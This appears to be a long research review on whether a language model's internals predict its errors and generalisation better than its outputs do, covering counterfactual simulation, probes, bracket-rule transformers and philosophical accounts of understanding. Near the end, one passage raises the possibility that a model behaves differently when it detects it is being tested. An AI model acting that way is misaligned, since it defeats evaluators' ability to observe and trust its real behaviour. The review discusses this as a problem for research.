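In the country task, the prompt gives two example cities with their countries before asking about a new city. Huang and colleagues chose both examples from the same country and varied that country. With Vietnam, the model's accuracy fell only from 90% to 89%, and confidence predicted errors as well as counterfactual simulation did (AUC 0.933 and 0.932). With Suriname, accuracy fell to 72% and the AUC of confidence dropped to 0.739, while that of counterfactual simulation was still 0.931.

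A plausible explanation is that the examples bias the model toward repeating "Suriname", possibly with high confidence. The activation at the city's name could still encode the right country. If it does, copying that activation into another prompt would produce the right country, and the mismatch with "Suriname" would reveal the error.

*The Confidence Manifold* describes a similar weakness of output-based scores. On TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions, these scores had an AUC of 0.44 to 0.64, compared with 0.80 to 0.94 for probes trained on labelled answers. But on three standard question sets, asking Qwen2-7B whether its answer was true gave an AUC of 0.93 to 0.95, about as good as the internal method. Output confidence is least useful when a model is confidently wrong, which is when a warning would be most valuable.

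Even when a predictor has a high AUC, most of its warnings can be wrong if the model makes few errors. The model still answered 91% of the price questions correctly when the prices were in pounds. Suppose a predictor catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 20% of correct answers. Out of 1,000 answers, it flags 72 of the 90 wrong ones and 182 of the 910 right ones, so only 28% of its warnings are correct. On the balanced test sets, which have equal numbers of right and wrong answers, 80% of its warnings would be correct.

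### Larger models judging their own code

Huang and colleagues tested altered prompts only on the 8B model. On ordinary country prompts, counterfactual simulation also worked well in Llama 2 13B, with an AUC of 0.877 compared with 0.649 for confidence. The swaps required too much computing power for Llama 3 70B, so the team measured only confidence, which had an AUC of 0.898.

The closest thing to a replication on newer and larger models is *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026). The team asked Qwen3-Coder-30B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to write programs and then judge, with a single "yes" or "no", whether each program was correct. Tests showed whether each judgement was right. The team fitted predictors on programs in one language (Python, C++ or Java) and tried them on programs in the other two.

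| Predictor | Qwen3-Coder, same language | Qwen3-Coder, new language | gpt-oss, same language | gpt-oss, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.644 | 0.643 | 0.542 | 0.536 |
| Correctness probe | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.774 | 0.668 |
| Value probing | 0.758 | 0.728 | 0.713 | 0.646 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.759 | 0.728 | 0.808 | 0.691 |

Qwen3-Coder showed a weaker version of the earlier pattern. All three internal methods did equally well in the same language, but the performance of the two based on a mechanism dropped less in a new one. Value probing beat the best method that ignored the mechanism by an average of 0.042 (margin of error 0.021). For gpt-oss, neither mechanism-based method was significantly better.

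The predictors had more difficulty with a change in the type of problem. Those trained on LiveCodeBench's algorithm puzzles failed on practical tasks from BigCodeBench. For Qwen3-Coder, all three internal methods fell to between 0.45 and 0.49, below confidence at 0.55. In the opposite direction, the mechanism-based methods reached 0.68 and 0.70, close to confidence at 0.67. No method transferred reliably in both directions. The mechanism-based methods also had no advantage in predicting whether the program worked, rather than whether the model had judged it correctly.

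To find what produced the gain, Campos and colleagues also compared reading the located part of Qwen3-Coder's activation with copying it into other runs. Reading worked as well as copying, whereas in Huang and colleagues' tasks value probing was usually much worse. The choice of part did matter, since the one found by the search gave AUCs of 0.70 to 0.75 in new languages, compared with 0.48 to 0.61 for randomly chosen parts of the same size.

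In gpt-oss, however, a location could strongly control the model's answer without helping to predict its errors. In some layers, swaps changed the judgement as intended 91% to 95% of the time, yet value probing there scored only 0.52 to 0.58 in new languages, no better than with random parts. Huang and colleagues had seen a weaker version of this in some early layers, which controlled the answer well but predicted errors poorly. A model may represent its verdict just as clearly when the verdict is wrong. If so, locating the verdict tells researchers only what the model will answer, which they could also learn from its output.

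Much of the predictive success also came from recognising difficult problems. Among candidate programs for the same problem, the AUC for Qwen3-Coder's judgements in new languages was only about 0.62 for all three trained methods. In predicting whether a program worked, a probe applied to the problem before the model had written any code did as well in the same language (0.891) as one applied to the finished program (0.886). Such a probe can help decide which problems need more testing, but it doesn't show whether a particular solution came from sound reasoning.

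### Other internal signals

Komanduri, Afshar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness*, tested a related method that doesn't require a proposed mechanism for the task. They pushed the activations towards or away from the word the model seemed about to output and recorded the smallest push that changed its answer. Wrong answers usually changed with a smaller push than right ones. Across five question sets and three models of up to 12 billion parameters, the AUC for predicting errors from the size of this push was between 0.56 and 0.75.

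The push test often did worse than measures based on output. On Llama 3.1 8B's answers to trivia questions, the push test scored 0.743, while a measure of how widely the model spread its probability over possible next tokens scored 0.834. Combining the two gave 0.846. On medical questions, adding the push test to the same output measure lowered the AUC from 0.753 to 0.736. The study did not alter the questions, so we don't know whether the push test would be more reliable than confidence under changed conditions.

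Probes on a model's activations do not always predict its errors better than its outputs do. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), probes on Gemma 3 27B's activations from just before it answered predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.59, compared with 0.62 for adjusted output confidence. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that probes could predict correctness even from positions where interventions had no effect.

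### A stronger behavioural opponent

Huang and colleagues compared their methods with only one kind of behavioural evidence, the probabilities of the words in the answer. A tester who can question the model further can collect much more behavioural evidence than this.

In *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025) asked a model about 50 questions after each answer, such as whether it could explain the answer. They recorded the probability of "yes" for each question and trained a linear classifier on these probabilities and the model's other confidence scores. The replies don't have to be honest or accurate, as long as they differ between right and wrong answers. On grade-school mathematics problems, the method predicted GPT-4o mini's errors with an AUC of 0.732, while the other output-based methods reached at most 0.555.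 For Llama 3 models of up to 70 billion weights, the method often matched or beat a probe on the last token's activation.

Like the probe, this method learns from labelled right and wrong answers, so comparing the two is fairer than comparing a trained probe with raw confidence. Sam and colleagues report that their classifiers also transferred well to new datasets. They did not test the classifiers against counterfactual simulation, so it is hard to say whether Huang and colleagues' advantage would hold against a stronger behavioural method.

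Another way to predict errors is to reword the question and see whether the answer changes. In one comparison in *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026), agreement across rewordings predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.703 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.762 for Llama 3.1 405B. Repeating the original question worked about as well (0.737 and 0.752), while the models' stated confidence was a much weaker predictor (0.511 and 0.578). This fits with *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026), which found only weak agreement between stated confidence and internal confidence signals across 30 models.

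The best-performing internal method also relied on behavioural evidence. Huang and colleagues chose tasks that the model usually got right, took the proposed mechanisms from earlier research, and located the variables by checking whether swaps changed the output as predicted. Their result supports adding knowledge of a mechanism to behavioural tests, but shows little about how well internal evidence would work alone.

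### From predicting errors to judging understanding

A system that understands very little can still make predictable errors. The imaginary program LOOK-UP has a table of observed falls. Anyone who can read the table can predict the program's failures perfectly, and this predictability is a reason to doubt that the program understands falling objects.

Counterfactual simulation provides more specific evidence because the mechanism it checks is a sensible way to do the task. When Llama 3 8B answers a price question correctly, it usually seems to have compared the price with both bounds. This supports a claim about how the model gets its right answers, but doesn't show how often the method will work on new questions. A model can have a good method and still often fail to apply it. In the names task, where the proposed mechanism is well supported, rewriting the prompt as a story reduced accuracy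 from 98% to 71%.

The predictors in this contest also had access to the model's run on each altered prompt, so they could detect an error as it happened. That is easier than examining a model on familiar questions and forecasting how it will handle unfamiliar ones. A claim that a model understands something usually requires that kind of forecast.

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which entrants are given a model and an olympiad problem it has solved, and must predict whether it will still succeed after a specified type of change, such as new variable names or an irrelevant detail. Entrants may use activations, output probabilities or both. The organisers had mathematicians write out the steps behind each solution so that a program could generate new versions with known answers. In one example, GPT-5.2 solved a triangle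 problem every time in its original wording but only 60% of the time when it was reworded. In another, typing errors reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate from 60% to 30%. These are selected cases, so they don't show how common such drops are.

In the organisers' first trials, on an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a probe on the last token of the problem predicted robustness with 58% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. A classifier based on signs of uncertainty while the model wrote out its reasoning reached 69%. The margins of error, about 8 and 10 points, are too wide to establish which is better. Štefánik and colleagues scheduled the competition's workshop for 11 or 12 December 2026.

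## Predicting which rule a model will follow

The 100 copies of BERT scored almost equally well on ordinary sentence pairs but very differently on swapped sentences. Li, Wattenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tested whether they could predict such differences from models' internals. They trained 270 small transformers on a task that two rules solve equally well, then tried to predict from each model's attention on familiar inputs which rule it would follow when the rules gave different answers.

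### Two rules for the same brackets

Each model reads a string of round brackets and labels it True or False. Let the depth at position *j* be

$$d(j) = \text{opening brackets up to } j \;-\; \text{closing brackets up to } j.$$

The counting rule labels a string True if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones, so that the depth ends at 0. The nesting rule also requires that the depth never fall below 0, because a negative depth means a bracket has closed before any matching one opened. The training data contained only strings on which the two rules agree.

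| String | Depth at each position | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Kind of string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | 1, 2, 1, 0 | True | True | Familiar |
| `())(((` | 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 2 | False | False | Familiar |
| `())(` | 1, 0, −1, 0 | True | False | Unfamiliar |

After training, every model was at least 99% accurate on new strings of the familiar kinds. Li and colleagues then gave the models 1,000 strings of the unfamiliar kind.

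This is a small version of a puzzle from the philosopher Saul Kripke. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) applies the puzzle to language models. Suppose someone has only ever added numbers below 57. Their answers fit addition, but they also fit "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Nothing in the past answers determines whether 68 + 57 should be 125 or 5. Barman and colleagues conclude that success on a finite set of tests, even unfamiliar ones, can't by itself establish that a model has learned a general rule. The bracket models illustrate the problem, because some followed neither of the two rules.

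### Three groups of models

The models had one, two or three layers and two or four attention heads per layer. They also differed in their random starting weights, training data order and strength of weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training. Li and colleagues scored the unfamiliar strings by the nesting rule, so a model that follows that rule gets 100% and one that counts instead gets 0%.

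Only 28 models reached 90%, and only three got every string right, so a "nesting" model here is one that mostly rejects badly nested strings. No single-layer model learned to do this. Sixty-six models scored exactly 0%, and 61 of these had a single layer.

Another 18 models, all with one layer, scored about 55%, which is close to chance, but their answers were nearly identical. They labelled a string True if it began with an opening bracket and False if it began with a closing one, and about 55% of the test strings begin with a closing bracket. On familiar strings, this first-symbol rule would be only about 75% accurate, because it would accept half of the False strings. Li and colleagues suspect that it comes from a leftover circuit that the models learned to suppress on familiar strings but not on unfamiliar ones. All 18 were trained without weight decay, which tends to remove weights that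 a model doesn't need. Many other one-layer models seemed to pass through the same phase before they settled on counting.

A simpler possibility is that these models follow a single rule throughout, answering True whenever the counts are equal and the first bracket is an opening one. Every properly nested string starts with an opening bracket, so this rule would give the right answer on every familiar string. On the unfamiliar strings, where the counts are always equal, the answer would depend only on the first bracket. On either explanation, the models' answers to familiar strings gave no sign that the first bracket mattered.

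### Attention to misplaced brackets

For the forecast, Li and colleagues looked at how each attention head divides its attention among the brackets when the model reaches the end of a string and labels it. They called a head hierarchical if its attention separated the positions with negative depth from all the others on at least 80% of the strings that contain both kinds of position. Some familiar strings contain both, such as `())(((`. A model can reject that string by counting alone, so attention to its misplaced third bracket hints that the model tracks more than it needs to.

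Most hierarchical heads were of two types. A violation-detecting head always attends more to positions with negative depth. A sign-matching head attends more to those positions only if the whole string ends at a negative depth, and otherwise attends more to the other positions. In `())(((`, which ends at depth 2, a violation-detecting head attends more to the third bracket and a sign-matching head attends more to the other five. Among models with hierarchical heads, 81% had the sign-matching type, 9% the violation-detecting type and 8% both.

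No hierarchical head appeared in any model's first layer, which may explain why one-layer models never learned to nest. A head can't attend to positions by depth until an earlier step has calculated the depth. In a hand-written bracket algorithm that Friedman and colleagues describe, the first layer attends equally to every bracket so far, counting each opening bracket as +1 and each closing bracket as −1. The average at position *j* is *d*(*j*)/*j*, where *d*(*j*) is the depth, and the second layer uses this average.

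Having a hierarchical head was a good predictor that a model would follow the nesting rule. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those that had such a head on familiar strings went on to reject most badly nested strings. However, 32% of the models that followed the nesting rule had no such head, so the prediction was wrong for them.

Li and colleagues also tested forecasts on models left out of the fitting and compared them with a forecast that used only the training settings. The table gives each forecast's AUC for picking out the nesting models.

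| Information used | New models, familiar settings | New combination of layers and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model has a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Someone who has already trained similar models with the same settings can therefore make the best forecast without examining the new model's internals. Internal evidence gave better forecasts only when the settings were new.

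The general statistics included the largest attention weight and the share of attention on the last tenth of the string. They don't use depth, but they predicted about as well as the hierarchical heads. The forecast therefore doesn't depend much on the researchers' interpretation of what the heads do, although the interpretation makes it easier to understand.

### Turning statements into questions

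The second test used 79 larger transformers that turn English statements into questions, each with six layers and about 19 million weights. For "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", the answer begins "Does my unicorn move". A model can get this right by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. The two rules give different results for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". Moving the main auxiliary gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", while moving the first one gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

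All 79 models scored perfectly on familiar sentences. In 59 of them, Li and colleagues found attention heads in the first three layers that put more than a fifth of their attention on the main auxiliary in at least 80% of familiar sentences. Of these 59 models, 76% mostly followed the main-clause rule on unfamiliar sentences. Among all the models that mostly followed the rule on unfamiliar sentences, 85% had such heads.

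These figures imply that about 45 of the 59 models with the head followed the main-clause rule, compared with about 8 of the 20 without it. The head's presence therefore helps predict which rule a model will follow, but about two-thirds of all the models followed the main-clause rule. The AUC was 0.76.

The forecast is weaker, probably because the main auxiliary in familiar sentences is also the first one, so a head that attends to "does" could be used for either rule. The bracket heads are better evidence because counting alone doesn't require a model to single out positions with negative depth.

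### A pattern that works against the rule it predicts

To check whether the bracket models use these patterns, Li and colleagues then replaced every head's attention with equal attention to all earlier tokens. This removes the patterns but leaves the rest of the network in place. The change usually made models worse at nesting if they had violation-detecting heads on unfamiliar strings, but usually improved nesting if they had sign-matching heads on those strings, even though the presence of either type of head predicted nesting about equally well. Changing one head at a time, or using each head's average attention instead of equal attention, led to the same conclusion.

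*Causation Does Not Imply Correlation*, a workshop paper by Kaufmann, Li and colleagues (2024), reported early results from the project. In the full results, the reversal appeared when the researchers sorted heads by what they do on unfamiliar strings. But when they sorted heads by what they do on familiar strings, as in the forecast, removing attention patterns tended to reduce nesting for both types. Heads can change roles between the two kinds of string, and a quarter of the heads that matched signs on familiar strings became violation detectors on unfamiliar ones.

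A pattern can be a sign that a model will follow the nesting rule and still interfere with that rule, just as large brakes are a sign that a car is fast even though they slow it down. A sign-matching head can exist only in a model that computes something about depth, which the nesting rule also requires. Li and colleagues conjecture that these heads are either side effects of learning to nest or useful parts that malfunction on unfamiliar strings. They doubt that the heads are left over from early training, because weight decay made them more common.

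Larger models also contain parts that oppose the answer they accompany. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied four models with 7 to 9 billion weights as they judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. The team turned the signal in these core neurons up or down and measured how much each later component supported the right verdict. Within the normal range, the support followed a straight line,

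$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda,$$

where λ is 1 in normal running and 0 when the core neurons carry no information about the verdict. If a component's own contribution is 1 and γ is −3, for example, it opposes the verdict by 2 in normal running but supports it by 1 once the signal is gone. Of the 81 components tested, 52 had a reliably negative γ and 16 a reliably positive one. The team had chosen components linked to words for truth and falsity, so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

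Ahmad and colleagues did not compare models that follow different rules. But if a component usually counters a signal, its presence suggests that the signal is there too, so the component would be a useful predictor of which rule a model will follow.

### Why the familiar strings hid the effect

Removing the attention patterns reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average. Across models, this effect correlated at just 0.24 with the effect on unfamiliar strings. A researcher who tested only familiar strings would conclude that the patterns hardly matter.

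The correlation is probably low partly because accuracy on familiar strings barely changed, which leaves little variation to compare. Accuracy barely changed because a model that attends equally to every bracket can still average the +1s and −1s, which is all that counting requires, and counting solves every familiar string. Equal attention can even support the nesting rule in principle, if one layer computes the depths and the next checks whether any are negative.

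Li and colleagues suggest that the models contain backup circuits that make up for the loss on familiar strings but become unreliable on unfamiliar ones. Backups are known to hide a component's importance. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) examined GPT-2 Small's eight known backup heads, which help supply the right name when the main heads are missing. Ranking heads by the effect of removing each one alone separated the backups from other heads with an AUC of only 0.60. Ranking them by how much their importance grew after the three main heads were removed raised the AUC to 0.94.

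Causal results can change with the data even when a model's mechanism does not. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task that requires copying a token from earlier in the text. Circuits found with rare tokens contained different connections from circuits found with common tokens. Yet connections specific to one group of tokens also helped with the others, and in all but the smallest model a shared core achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The search had picked different parts of what seems to be one mechanism.

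### Does the evidence have to be causal?

Huang and colleagues found that the features a model uses best predict its errors, which supports the common view that only such features can be reliable evidence about its behaviour. The bracket models are a counterexample to the strict version of this view. Their attention patterns helped predict behaviour on unfamiliar strings even when removing those patterns improved that behaviour. In the question models, removing the predictive heads changed accuracy on unfamiliar sentences by less than one percentage point.

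Huang and colleagues predicted whether one model's answer to a particular prompt was right, so a disturbance in the mechanism on that prompt was directly relevant. Li and colleagues instead predicted a lasting difference between models, so any reliable trace of the rule was enough.

Joshi and colleagues give the main argument for caution, which is that correlations may not carry over to new conditions, and someone who doesn't know why a method works can't say when it will stop working. The head forecast's AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.73 under new training settings, which fits this concern. But causal results don't automatically carry over either, as the bracket models show.

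A comparison of image classifiers gives more support to the causal side. Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, ranked 48 networks by how well they would recognise objects in an unfamiliar style of picture. They extracted a circuit for each class of object and compared circuits across styles:

$$\text{score} = \text{mean similarity, same class} - \text{mean similarity, different classes}.$$

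The ranking correlated at 0.88 with the networks' actual accuracy, compared with 0.14 to 0.58 for three standard measures of similarity between activations. Banerjee and colleagues argue that two networks can compute nearly identical activations in different ways, and that measures of activations can't detect the difference. But their score also treats same-class and different-class similarity separately, which the standard measures don't fully do, so its advantage may not come from the circuits alone.

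### Two strings that separate three rules

Once someone knows the candidate rules, a behavioural test is much easier than any of these forecasts. Two strings are enough to distinguish the three rules that the bracket models followed.

| Rule | `())(` | `))((` |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | True | True |
| First symbol | True | False |
| Nesting | False | False |

Since few models followed the nesting rule perfectly, a tester would need more than two strings in practice, but a few dozen would still be easy to run. Li and colleagues also needed the behavioural results to check their forecasts and to fit the one based on general attention statistics.

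An internal forecast is most useful when nobody has yet thought of the right test. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, propose using a model's internals on familiar inputs to predict which unfamiliar inputs might cause trouble. For example, a researcher who finds a head that singles out misplaced brackets might try strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but bad nesting. But Li and colleagues already had the nesting rule in mind when they defined hierarchical heads. They discovered the first-symbol rule from the models' answers, and they have not located the circuit they suspect causes it.

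The bracket models have at most about 153,000 weights, so Li and colleagues could train hundreds of them. Developers of leading models can't train that many, and the rules behind most real tasks are unknown. Li and colleagues also expect individual heads to have less distinct roles in larger models. The competition that Štefánik and colleagues are running partly makes up for the shortage of models by treating each pairing of a model with a problem as a separate case, so eight models and 150 training problems give about 1,200 cases.

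Early results from larger models are less encouraging. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to predict how edits to a prompt would change a language model's behaviour. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than agents that only read the transcript.

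## Which evidence should decide

When Karvonen and colleagues let AI agents read a model's activations, the agents got no better at predicting its behaviour. Even if that result held generally, there might be another reason to look inside a model. According to an old argument in philosophy, two systems could behave identically although only one of them understands anything.

### A machine that looks up its replies

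The best-known version of the argument is in Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block argued against the view that a system is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to whatever anyone says to it. He pointed out that people can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. In his thought experiment, a huge team of programmers lists all those in which one party's replies make sense, perhaps by writing what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. A simple machine stores the list. When the tester types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After the tester's next sentence, it does the same with the conversations that match everything typed so far.

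This machine would do well in any typed conversation of up to an hour. Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every clever reply. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's games look brilliant but are not evidence of his own intelligence.

If Block is right, the way a system produces its answers can show that it isn't intelligent, however well it behaves. But an intelligent system need not work as people do. Block imagines Martians who think by very different methods and says that it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent. His argument rules out one method, and he admits that he can't say much about what the acceptable ones have in common. We therefore can't use the argument to determine which internal findings would show that a system is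 intelligent.

Some philosophers doubt that using a lookup table is enough to disqualify a system from understanding. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, points out that the table wouldn't have to be written by hand. If a program could simulate a human mind, automatic rules could in principle convert it into a table that gives the same replies. McDermott argues that anyone who credits the original program with mental states should credit the converted version too.

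### Systems too small for the table

Block considered the objection that his machine would be impossibly large. He took an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words and supposed that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's conversation might contain 100 sentences, which gives

$$(10^{15})^{100} = 10^{1500}$$

conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replied that the machine only has to be logically possible. His opponents were defining intelligence, and one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute a definition.

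Shieber (2006), in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, accepts this but asks what a conversation reveals about machines that could actually exist. By Shieber's estimate, the whole universe can store about 10¹²⁰ bits, which he raises to 10²⁰⁰ to be safe. English carries about 5 bits of information per word, so a conversation of *n* words could go in roughly 2⁵ⁿ ways. A table with an entry for each must satisfy

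$$2^{5n} \le 10^{200}, \quad\text{so}\quad n \le \frac{200\,\log_2 10}{5} \approx 133.$$

At 200 words a minute, even a table that filled the universe would run out after about 40 seconds of conversation. Shieber's *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014) also allows for the time signals need to cross such a large store, which reduces the limit to about 27 seconds. A machine with a radius of one mile and a more realistic storage density would last less than six seconds.

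The same reasoning applies to a real model such as Llama 3 8B, whose roughly 8 billion weights take up about 1.3 × 10¹¹ bits at the usual precision. That is enough for a table covering about seven words of conversation. So when the model replies sensibly to a new paragraph, it cannot be looking up the whole paragraph in a table.

A table of answers can be small if the subject is narrow. All the sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 300 would fit in about a tenth of a megabyte. Shieber's argument also assumes that testers draw their questions from the full range of possible conversations. A public benchmark covers a tiny part of that range, and a model can easily store its answers.

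A small system can also use tricks. Block suggested combining a smaller table with the methods of Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist, a short program that looked for words such as "father" and turned "I" into "you". BERT's word-overlap rule is a similar trick, since it takes little space but gives an answer for any number of sentences. A model too small to store Block's table has to compress what it learned, but it may compress it into shortcuts like these.

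Some critics suggest that models use a looser kind of table, which groups similar inputs. *Representation in large language models* gives the example of a translator that has stored the French for "kitten" and translates "kitty" correctly because the two words share pairs of letters. It argues that such groups are already representations of the input. It also describes an experiment by Patel and Pavlick that is hard to explain by stored answers. They showed a GPT model 60 colour codes with their names, then asked it to name codes from another part of the spectrum. The right name was among the model's top three answers 34% of the time. They then rotated the colour space so that every code had a new name but the relations between colours stayed the same. The model scored 36%, compared with 13% when the names were random.

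The same work argues that no behaviour, however flexible, can prove that a system uses a representation. In its example, Maha is driving home by her usual route when her partner asks her to collect the children from school. If she succeeds, she may have used a map, tried every street or taken every right turn, which happens to work in her town. But closing one of those turns would show whether she was relying on right turns, and a very long drive would suggest that she had tried every street. The example is therefore a better argument against relying on a single success than against behavioural evidence in general.

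Block also replied to the objection that his machine is too large by arguing that requiring an intelligent system to be compact sets a condition on its internals. Shieber's defence of conversation as a test does depend on such a condition, but the condition is easy to check because every machine is smaller than the universe.

### Three tiers of understanding

To go beyond ruling out lookup tables, researchers need a theory of which mechanisms amount to understanding. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) starts from the idea that to understand something is to grasp how its parts connect, and distinguishes three tiers of understanding. The table applies these tiers to a story in which a bus with 36 passengers picks up 59 more.

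| Tier | What the model has inside | In the bus story |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | One feature that unites the different ways a thing can appear | It treats "36" and "thirty-six" as the same number |
| State of the world | Links between features that record facts and change with events | It keeps track of how many people are on the bus |
| Principled | A compact circuit that connects many facts through a rule | It gets 95 by a procedure that also works for other sums |

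Beckmann and Queloz's main example of the conceptual tier is a feature that researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet. It responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, and reached its highest values only when the bridge was present. When the researchers fixed it at ten times its normal maximum, the model claimed to be the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz take this as evidence that the model uses the feature much as people use a concept. The response across languages and pictures supports this well, but the intervention is weaker evidence because the feature never reaches such a value in normal use.

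They also cite "grokking" as an early sign that training can produce more than memorisation. For a long time, a network appears only to memorise its training examples, then it suddenly starts getting new ones right. Its internal complexity usually falls at the same time, which suggests that it has replaced many stored cases with something more compact.

Beckmann and Queloz emphasise that a model can run mechanisms from several tiers at once. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, estimates the size of a sum while separately recalling its last digit. It therefore makes more sense to ask which mechanisms handle a particular task than which tier the whole model has reached. This lets Beckmann and Queloz accept that models understand some things while also relying on crude rules.

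Finding a sound mechanism inside a model does not show how often the model uses it, because the model may still answer many questions with a cruder one. To find out, researchers have to test the model on cases where the two mechanisms would give different answers.

What people conclude from the evidence also depends on their theory of understanding. Someone who believes that understanding requires conscious experience could accept every finding about circuits and still deny that a model understands anything.

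Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, sets a standard that combines internal and behavioural requirements. A system understands some property of a subject if it meets three conditions:

- It has an internal model that captures real regularities in the subject.
- Stable rules connect that model to the subject.
- The model supports reliable predictions.

A regularity counts as real if it allows a description that is shorter than a full list of the data and predicts better than chance. Understanding comes in degrees, and a system that only memorises does not understand.

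Freeborn trained a small network on the shape of a hilly landscape. It had about 700 adjustable numbers and more than 260,000 training points, so it could not have stored the points one by one. But it did not find the formula that generated the landscape either. Networks of this type divide their input into regions and apply a simple linear rule in each:

$$f(x) = A_k x + b_k \quad \text{for } x \text{ in region } k.$$

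The result was a patchwork of flat pieces that closely followed the hills. Freeborn argues that deep learning systems often have this kind of "fractured understanding", which is accurate in many places but not unified by a few general principles.

Both accounts allow for a mixture of good and bad mechanisms, but they could disagree about a model that has a good mechanism and uses it badly. The taxi model trained on random walks has an accurate internal map but still fails many rides with heavy detours. Beckmann and Queloz could credit it with understanding the map and attribute the failures to other mechanisms. For Freeborn, unreliable predictions reduce the understanding itself. However, Freeborn does not apply the account to language models, and doing so would require separate evidence on whether they understand language and whether that gives them an understanding of the world.

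### Belief, acceptance and changes of setting

Friedman and Duede argue that researchers should start with behaviour. They object to the common method of listing the features a belief should have and then searching a model for an internal state that has them. One such list requires the states to be mostly true and coherent, to work across subjects, and to guide what the model writes.

But acceptance could meet many of the same requirements. A lawyer may accept that her client is innocent for the purposes of a trial without believing it. The claims she accepts are consistent and guide what she says in court. The difference appears only when circumstances change, because beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across settings, while acceptance depends on what is at stake. If the client later asked for a loan, the lawyer's answer might show what she really believed.

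A probe trained on true and false sentences in a single setting cannot make this distinction. Many truth probes do poorly on models playing characters with false beliefs, which suggests that the problem is practical as well as philosophical.

Friedman and Duede recommend observing models across many kinds of conversation, varying the model's training and standing instructions, the type of prompt, the tools available and the earlier text. They cite a study in which Geng and colleagues asked models for their views on questions such as whether to ban single-use plastics, and gave them related choices, such as between disposable and reusable cutlery. Both the models' stated views and their choices shifted after they had read about the subject or debated it. Friedman and Duede consider this finding useful for deciding how far to trust a model in long conversations, whether or not the model has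 beliefs. They also call for severe tests, which a model would almost certainly fail if it lacked the ability being tested.

This is a strong argument against relying on internal evidence from one setting, but internal evidence can also come from many settings. Researchers could run a truth probe on the same statement while varying the evidence and the stakes. If the reading changed with the evidence but not with the stakes, that would suggest belief, as long as the probe stayed accurate throughout. Outputs alone are also ambiguous. A model that changes its position after a debate may have revised its view or may be going along with the other speaker.

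Friedman and Duede want researchers to keep using internal methods, but say these are not "the whole or even the largest part of the story". The argument about acceptance supports the claim that internal methods are not the whole story, but not the further claim that they are not the largest part. That further claim is a judgement about where research effort will produce results.

Their own example from neuroscience shows the two kinds of evidence working together. Some fish find their way by sensing electric fields, and researchers had studied them by applying signals to the whole body. By watching the fish hunt, they learned that whole-body signals mostly resemble communication, while prey produce much narrower ones. This led them to apply narrow signals, and they discovered a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed.

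Some defenders of internal evidence think behavioural evidence is needed too. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Goldstein and Levinstein argue that to have beliefs and desires, a system needs both internal representations and dispositions to act in suitable ways. But they think researchers have an advantage in studying language models, because every number inside a model can be inspected. The disputes over probes show that access to these numbers does not settle what they represent.

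Behavioural tests often depend on assumptions about what is inside the system being tested. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) discusses tests of whether a child knows that other people can hold false beliefs. GPT-3 did about as well on such tests as nine-year-olds, but small changes to the stories made language models do much worse. A child's correct answer is informative partly because psychologists know something about how children solve these problems. With a language model, researchers need separate evidence that the test measures the same ability.

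A model may also behave differently when it detects that someone is testing it. Varying the setting helps only if some of the settings don't look like tests to the model. Friedman and Duede raise this problem without solving it, and it is probably the best reason not to rely on behaviour alone.

### Prediction as a common measure

Another approach is to judge all evidence by how well it predicts what a model will do on new inputs. Researchers would make their forecasts before running the model, some using only its past behaviour and others also using its internals. The contribution of the internal evidence would then be

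$$\text{gain} = \text{score}(\text{behaviour and internals}) - \text{score}(\text{behaviour alone}).$$

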